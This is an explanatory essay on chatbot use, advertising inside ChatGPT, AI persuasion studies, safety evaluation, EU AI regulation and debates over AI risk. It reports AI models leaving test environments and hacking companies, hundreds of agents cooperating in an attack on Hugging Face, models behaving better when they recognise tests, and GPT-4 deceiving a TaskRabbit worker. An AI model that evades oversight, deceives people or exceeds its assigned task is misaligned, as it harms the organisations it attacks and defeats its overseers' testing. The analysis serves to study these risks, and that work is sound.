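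Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier training. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini models had left their test environment and hacked three companies. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the serious ones.

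The pauses did not stop new releases for long. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of customers. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #197*, found Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

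## What the systems are used for now, and advertising inside chatbots

Most people who use language models ask for advice, look something up or get help with writing. These uses are very different from the tests that went wrong in July 2026. Chatbots now do some of what search engines did, but they have not replaced the older systems that choose ads and recommend videos, which bring in more revenue than ever. ChatGPT has also carried ads since February 2026.

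### What people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using earlier messages in the conversation as context, so no person had to read them.

Nearly 80% of the messages fell into three groups: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Practical guidance is advice fitted to the user, such as a marathon training plan. Seeking information covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as a marathon's qualifying times. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied.

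| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not for work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

Work use more than tripled in a year, but its share fell because other use grew eightfold.

Only 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's sample concerned programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier estimate based on forum posts and articles had ranked therapy and companionship first. People probably write about a chatbot that comforted them more often than about one that fixed a covering letter, so OpenAI's sample is better evidence of how common each use is. Even so, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day is about 50 million.

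Both small figures may be too low. The sample left out deleted conversations, and people who confide in a chatbot may well delete the conversation afterwards. It also left out company accounts, which many programmers use, as well as users under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) counts what the company's chatbot, Claude, produces. Claude sorts the conversations itself by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, as the January edition explained (Anthropic, 2026). Outside Claude Code, the company's programming tool, 17% of conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes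 were 2.3 times as common as usual at 6 p.m.

Companies that once used machine learning only to decide who should see an ad now also use it to write ads. About 80% of the Claude conversations that produced marketing content were for work, and marketing copy was among the requests that dropped off at weekends.

Message counts become a less informative measure of use as agents do more of the work. In Anthropic's data, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Counting users' messages would make the Claude Code session look like much less use, although the model did more of the work.

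Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But about 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so the survey mainly shows what people close to the technology expect.

All these figures come from companies that sell the product. OpenAI published most of the prompts it used to sort messages and checked them against public conversations, which makes its categories easier to trust. But outsiders cannot sort the private messages in their own way, for example to count the users who seemed to be in distress.

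### The older business is still larger

According to their annual reports, Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, and Meta earned about $196 billion. That was nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue and almost all of Meta's. Together, the two companies averaged about $123 billion a quarter from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic $17 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). The two chatbot companies are growing much faster, but predicting what people will click and buy still brings in several times as much money as their models.

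The prediction systems have changed too, partly by borrowing from language models. In the older design, engineers boil a user's history down to a large set of inputs, such as how many cookery videos the person watched last week, and the model predicts a click from those. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), most of them at Meta, kept the history itself in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. They wrote it out as a sequence of items and actions, along these lines:

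pasta video, watched; football clip, skipped; bread video, liked; …

To rank a new video, the program adds it to the end of the sequence and the model predicts the user's next action. To find candidates, the model predicts the next item the user will respond to. Language models are pretrained on the same task, with words in place of posts and actions.

The researchers had to change the attention calculation. In an ordinary transformer, the weights on earlier items add up to 1, so the result is an average. If one person's history contained only one bread video and another's contained only fifty identical ones, the average would be the same, although the second person is keener on bread. Zhai and colleagues let the weights add up to more than 1, so that fifty videos count for more than one video does.

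Their largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters and raised a measure of engagement by 12.4% in tests on live users. Its predictions also kept improving steadily with more computing, much as language models' predictions do. Meta has since applied similar methods to advertising with GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which it uses to train the smaller models that choose ads. In November 2025 the company said GEM had raised conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed.

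Despite their name, these generative recommenders choose among existing posts and videos rather than creating new ones. Their objective is still to predict what the user will do next, which is a proxy for what the user wants.

### How an ad gets into ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults who used ChatGPT's free plan or Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the test originally worked. A labelled ad appeared below the answer. The system matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads, so someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several ads fitted, the most relevant came first. OpenAI said it would not show ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users who it knew or predicted were under 18.

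Advertisers' bids are now among the factors that decide which ad comes first, along with relevance, according to a later OpenAI help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. In a second page with the same title, written for advertisers, OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click and says the system considers "expected relevance and outcomes". Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for conversions instead of clicks. OpenAI has not published a formula, but a ranking that combines bids with expected outcomes works much like a search engine's ad auction.

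The main difference from search advertising is how much information the system can use. A search query is usually a few words, while a conversation about a holiday may mention the budget, the children's ages and a fear of flying. Advertisers use "context hints" to describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. These hints guide the matching but do not guarantee placement.

Advertisers do not see the conversations, and OpenAI gives them only totals such as views and clicks. A click can still reveal something about a user, because advertisers may attach their own tracking tags to the links. For example, a removals company could write an ad for people leaving a shared flat after a break-up and give it its own tag. If someone clicks on the ad, the company can guess why they are moving. The guess may be wrong, because the targeting hints are only a guide. OpenAI also says it has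 safeguards against very narrow targeting.

The label on ChatGPT's ads has also become easier to miss. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the ads first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top. Within months, they had no box and a less obvious label off to the side. OpenAI told the publication that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad".

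OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In late August the company announced that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, less than 200 days after the test began. By 21 October ads had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. On 30 November, the Monday after Thanksgiving, when American online shops hold sales, the rate briefly reached $3 billion a year. That is about $8 million in ads for the day, roughly 1% of what Google earned on an average day in 2025. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned against overselling the $3 billion figure, which was based on one day.

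It is less clear whether the ads work. Shortly before the August announcement, advertising agencies said they saw little return from them (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026)). AdExchanger cites an estimate that only about 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, so many who tried the ads had apparently stopped. Those who remain are selling a wider range of things. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites estimates from the data company Sensor Tower that shopping's share of American spending on the ads fell from 38% in April to 20% in September, while financial services rose from 2% to 13%. A bad loan can do more harm than a bad retail purchase, so keeping ads separate from answers matters more as financial services' share grows.

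### Do the ads affect the answers?

According to OpenAI's help page, ads in ChatGPT run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers cannot alter an answer, and the model has no access to an ad unless the user chooses to share it. If the system works as described, no company can pay to have ChatGPT recommend its product in an answer.

The design still allows a slower kind of influence. OpenAI trains the chat model and also earns money when people talk about things they might buy. If users like two versions of the model equally but one leads to more conversations about products, the company has a financial reason to release that version, even though no advertiser had any say in the model. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust above revenue, but only the company can see how it makes such choices.

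Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can explore the causes, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. In Anthropic's view, even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would create an incentive to keep people talking. The company left open the possibility of changing this policy and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

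The argument is sound, but refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. PYMNTS attributes Anthropic's lead in sales partly to its coding tool, which people pay for. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and ads are one of the few ways to earn money from the rest. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

Outsiders could test part of OpenAI's assurance. Free users can switch ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features, so a researcher could put the same questions to free accounts with and without ads. Suppose ChatGPT names a certain meal kit in 10% of its answers without ads and 12% with them. The researcher would need about 3,800 answers from each kind of account for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But if commercial interest in advertising had influenced the model's training, both kinds of account would show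 the same bias and the comparison would not reveal it. Detecting that bias would require testing successive versions of the model or seeing the company's records of how it chose between them.

### Chatbots against debating champions

Chatbots can already persuade people better than most people can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

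In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The partner was a person or one of several leading chatbots, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinions than the control chat did.

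| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | about 13 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had considerable help. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the chatbots' average.

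The chatbots' main advantage was how much they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while a chatbot sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the chatbots to roughly human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, those that made more claims changed opinions more. This does not quite prove that the claims caused the change, because the limit also made the messages shorter and slower.

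The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so claims did not have to be true to persuade. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Users therefore provide little check on a chatbot's accuracy, and most of the responsibility falls on whoever trains and instructs it.

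In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased average donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects of both on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months, when participants received a new £1 and decided again.

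The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long typed conversation with a stranger. A canvasser may be more persuasive in person, and a friend may be even more persuasive. The experiments are strong evidence that chatbots have an advantage in text, but do not show how often people outside a study would stay in such a conversation for 14 minutes.

### From opinions to purchases

The experiments do not measure the effect of ChatGPT's current ads. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, whereas OpenAI says its chat model normally has no information about which ad is on the screen. The advertiser writes the ad beforehand, and the user can ignore it.

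Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested ads inside the answer itself by giving 179 people a chatbot that could work personalised product recommendations into its replies. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred replies in which the ads were hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases. OpenAI separates ads from answers, which rules out ads inside replies, and these results are a good reason to keep that separation and to make the ad label hard to miss.

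The persuasion experiments are more relevant to a newer product. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses with selected American advertisers, according to CNA. PYMNTS reported in November that the company had introduced tools that let businesses use agents to talk to potential customers. This kind of ad can answer questions, respond to doubts and produce 300 words of reasons to buy in a second.

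Such an agent could be worth a lot to an advertiser. Suppose a company pays $4 per click and 2% of the people who click buy something, so each sale costs $200 in advertising. If talking to an agent raised the share who buy to 3%, the cost per sale would fall to $133. The company would prefer whichever version of the agent sold the most. Earlier chatbots learned to flatter users because they were trained on user ratings. If developers also trained the agent on sales instead of ratings, the training would reward false claims about the product that led to sales.

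The chatbots' effect on political opinions had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up months later. That may be reassuring about elections, which can be months away, but it is less reassuring about purchases, because the shopper has already paid by then. Many online buyers can return goods, and in the European Union they usually have 14 days to change their minds. This would protect them from a persuasive agent only if the effect wore off within that time, and the researchers took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

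## How safety assessment and law changed, and the dispute over what follows

An advertiser can easily count the sales a chatbot agent makes, but the count does not show whether the agent lied to make them. Engineers can test nearly everything a click-prediction model does, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Developers, lawmakers and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

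### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Engineers test a model that predicts clicks on records they kept out of training, then give the new version to a random share of users. If the old version gets clicks on 2.0% of views and the new one on 2.1%, about 315,000 views of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large search engine collects that many quickly. If the new version does worse, the company switches back and has lost a little revenue. The test can miss harms nobody measures, such as the arrest ads Sweeney found, but it covers the model's one task.

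Even a one-task model can fail when conditions change. In 2017 Epic, an American healthcare software company, released a program to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the program, but a 2021 study measured an AUC of only 0.63. Epic later stopped selling a single version for every hospital. The researchers could find the fault because each patient either developed sepsis or did not.

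A chatbot has no complete list of tasks, so testers have to sample. Suppose they run 3,000 independent conversations and see no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a billion conversations a week could still have a million failures in that time. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million conversations would take about three million trials without a failure.

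These limits hold only if real use resembles the trials. Suppose the model always fails in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in 10,000 real conversations. A random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including no conversations of this kind, yet they would cause 100,000 failures a week. Testers therefore also search for failures on purpose, which developers call red teaming. This finds more faults but doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often users will write the same prompts.

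A model's failure to show an ability in a test proves even less. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much prompting it to reason in steps improved its results. When Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. In 2026 two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The models' parameters stayed the same in both cases, so the lower scores had underestimated what the models could do.

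### Looking for dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and whether it would tend to. They defined extreme harm by its scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine kinds of dangerous ability a model could have, including hacking, deception, helping to acquire weapons and recognising when it is being tested.

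A test for a dangerous ability usually has four steps:

1. Testers describe a route to harm, such as a break-in at a power company.
2. They write tasks that cover the steps along this route. The tasks range from easy to very hard, so that testers can see a model approaching the danger point.
3. They give the model tools, careful prompts and sometimes extra training, so that a low score is less likely to reflect a poor set-up.
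4. They compare the results with a threshold and decide what protections the model needs.

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. As part of this work, the group used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Google DeepMind built a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

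It is harder to test whether a model would use a dangerous ability than whether it has one. A model may write that it doesn't object to being shut down, but that doesn't show what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest a deliberately pessimistic rule, which treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

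They also warned that a badly run test could cause the harm it was looking for. This happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI test of hacking ability led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers have written such tests into policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Under a typical framework, if tests suggest that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

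Companies can rewrite the safety frameworks they set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company pauses, a less careful one may do the work instead. But the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when it would have mattered most. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 came after incidents, so they are weak evidence that planned tests will stop a company in time.

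### When a model recognises the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

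Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, it can misbehave only in the other 300, and testers should expect about three failures. They would estimate the failure rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. If the model recognised every trial as a test, they would see no failures.

A model could come to behave like this without any plan to deceive. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like training, and tests often do. Shevlane and colleagues compare training a model to pass safety tests with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. They add that developers who never train on the tests but discard every model that fails may still gradually select methods that produce models which only appear safe.

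Testers can make trials more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations, and they can also look inside the network. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes weakening internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

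However, detecting a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had detected that they were in a test.

### The EU's rules for uses and for models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suited the one-task models of the time. A program that ranked job applicants would face strict rules because a mistake could deny someone a job, while a spam filter would face almost none.

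The approach did not suit a model that a company could sell without a specific purpose. Under the original proposal, a recruitment firm that built a tool on someone else's language model would have had to document and control a system whose most important part it had not trained and could not inspect. The model's developer, which could document and control that part, might have had no duties. Citing the draft Act's list of high-risk applications, Shevlane and colleagues also objected to rules based only on use, because a model with dangerous abilities can cause harm even when a company sells it for a seemingly harmless use.

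EU governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules because they feared harming European developers. The final Act, agreed in December, still kept separate rules for general-purpose models.

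All providers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla needed about

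6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³,

which is a seventeenth of the threshold. Computing is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a proxy for danger. A small, specialised model can be dangerous, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The table gives the dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

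| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine providers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
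| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on fabricated intimate images, in force since 2 December 2026, combines both approaches. It covers systems built to make such images and general-purpose systems that lack adequate safeguards.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules as long as it does not significantly change the design. The high-risk list includes targeting job advertisements but not ordinary click prediction.

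### Predictive systems and "normal technology"

The EU has postponed its rules for the kind of system that has caused some of the best-documented harm from machine learning. In 2013 the Dutch authorities began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly flagged about 30,000 parents, and the authorities demanded large repayments. Many of its decisions were based on incorrect data that the parents had no effective way to challenge. The government later resigned over the scandal.

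Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that make decisions about people based on predictions about their futures. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including systems for hiring, lending, bail and child protection. Their most important argument is that even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision.

Suppose a college can tutor one of two groups of 100 students. In the first, 60% will drop out without tutoring and 58% with it. In the second, 30% will drop out without tutoring and 10% with it. If the college uses a perfectly accurate model of who will drop out to choose the group at higher risk, it will tutor the first group and prevent two dropouts, when tutoring the second would have prevented 20. To choose well, the college needs to know how much tutoring changes each student's chances, but records of who dropped out in the past do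 not show this. The shop had the same problem when it wanted to know whether moving the beer would help.

The choice of what to predict can also mislead. ImpactPro, a program made by the healthcare company Optum, chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of black patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predictions can also fail when a tool is used in a new place. One American bail tool learned from about 1.5 million cases, but in some of the areas that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A judge there might see a label that stood for a 10% risk in the original data when the local risk was less than 1%.

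Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show that they avoid these faults. But judges who set bail without a program also make predictions, and Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) found that simple formulas did at least as well as experts in nearly every comparison. This objection is good when somebody has to make the decision anyway, but weaker for something like a search for welfare fraud, where officials can choose how many people to accuse. Wang and colleagues also point out that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money automation is meant to save.

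Two of the same researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, apply a similar scepticism to AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare it with earlier technologies whose effects depended on how people and organisations used them. They worry more about discrimination, surveillance, inequality and concentrated power than about an AI system taking over. They also think the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, but email filters and secure browsers can block phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

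Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary business caution to stop most badly behaved systems. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They also cite the boat that circled for points, and predict that systems trained in this way for open-ended work will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

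The Hugging Face incident is evidence against that prediction, because the agents were effective enough to break into another company. It also happened before the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to work, since OpenAI had not released the internal model that did most of it and Hugging Face had not chosen to use that model. But other parts of the incident fit their view, because exposed credentials are an old kind of security failure and Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it proved unreliable in tests, which is the caution they expect from a business.

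The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he disagrees with them about its risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concludes that AI is not normal, because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not know about. He thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so a ban on release would gain only a few months. They argue that governments should use any such delay to help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their weaknesses. They add that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years,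 and that defenders have benefited greatly from it.

They concede that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences caught up, and that the American government has a poor record of paying for such preparation. Their plan depends on work that governments often neglect, while restrictions on a few companies are at least easier to order. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects instead that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not show they will remain like those of earlier technologies.

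### Are the risks from general systems new?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats general-purpose AI as a subject of its own, and sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A faulty click model can only produce a wrong number, whereas a faulty agent can do anything its tools allow, and a developer may run hundreds of copies with the same fault. For example, in 2026, models from the same general family as those that people ask for recipes broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack that company.

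This is strong evidence of a new kind of failure but weaker evidence about catastrophe, because as far as the investigators reported, the agents took only limited private data and did not try to keep permanent control of anything. Someone who expects human extinction has to argue that similar failures will grow far larger as models improve and that people will not correct them in time.

Several people who build these systems do expect something like this. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his former colleague Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*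 (2026) objects that journalists accept such estimates too readily because the speakers build the technology. On this view, the industry has set the terms of the debate, and even its warnings promote its products by making them seem powerful.

That is a fair reason to be cautious about the numbers, but it does not show that the risk is small. Companies that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to break into each other's servers.

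Narayanan and Kapoor object that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, by which they mean that research might show the risk is really zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements of its path were imperfect, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters of misalignment have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate its probability. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, a policy that prevents the disaster is worth a hundred times as much by the first estimate as by the second, and no data can yet show which estimate is closer to the truth.

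Their argument is a good reason not to base laws on a single percentage. But "speculative" in this sense does not mean "unlikely", and astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they were measuring it. Testers can also study some of the uncertainty now, such as whether models that recognise tests behave worse outside them, and whether the fault becomes more or less common in larger models.

### The case for narrow systems

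If generality makes AI hard to test, one answer is to build less general systems. In *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that narrow systems are easier to predict. People cannot predict a top chess program's moves, but they know it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, they cannot fully predict the results, what kinds of things it will do or in which areas it will be able to do them. Aguirre wants society to avoid building systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous at once.

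KataGo supports his argument. Testers found a serious fault in it only after years of superhuman play, but the worst the fault could do was lose a game of Go. The Dutch case shows the argument's limits, because a program with one narrow task ruined families when officials gave it power over them. A predictable range of actions makes a system easier to test, but the damage it can do also depends on the decisions people base on its output.

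In a 2025 essay for The New York Times, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more practical argument, that the industry should put less effort into general chatbots and more into specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But companies have a strong reason to prefer general models. A firm with ten tasks would need separate training data and testing for each narrow model, whereas one general model might do all ten tolerably well on the first day.

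Drexler (2019) offers a compromise in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, including building new services. His example of a safe service is translation. A translator needs broad knowledge, since it may have to translate both medical reports and poems, but it needs no aims beyond translating the text it is given. In his view, people can therefore limit each task without limiting the system's knowledge, and even very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals.

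Drexler also argued that collusion between such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. OpenAI's hacking test was an unplanned trial of this claim. Each agent had one bounded task and was supposed to work alone, but hundreds cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of the same model, which probably made cooperation easier, and OpenAI was not running the monitors that might have stopped them. The incident therefore does not refute Drexler's design, but it shows that giving an agent a narrow task is not enough to keep it from acting outside that task.

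Drexler himself lists other dangers. People could use AI services to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid, and competition could favour services that are addictive or that give appealing but bad advice. The flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025, was an early example of the second danger.

### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the debate about general intelligence distracts from nearer threats. An expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need a model that was very good at biology, but it wouldn't have to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing letters. Transformer expects the first society-wide disasters to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others.

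A drug-discovery company gave an early demonstration with a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, penalizing those it predicted would be toxic. For *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reversed the penalty so that the program favored toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. Samuel had warned of a reversed sign in his checkers program, but here the researchers reversed it on purpose. The program did not need general intelligence to produce these molecules.

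The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a design. They would therefore put defences at the steps after design, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. But in 2025 Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that protein-design programs could alter the sequences of known toxins enough for some screening software to miss them. The software's makers then improved it, and it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

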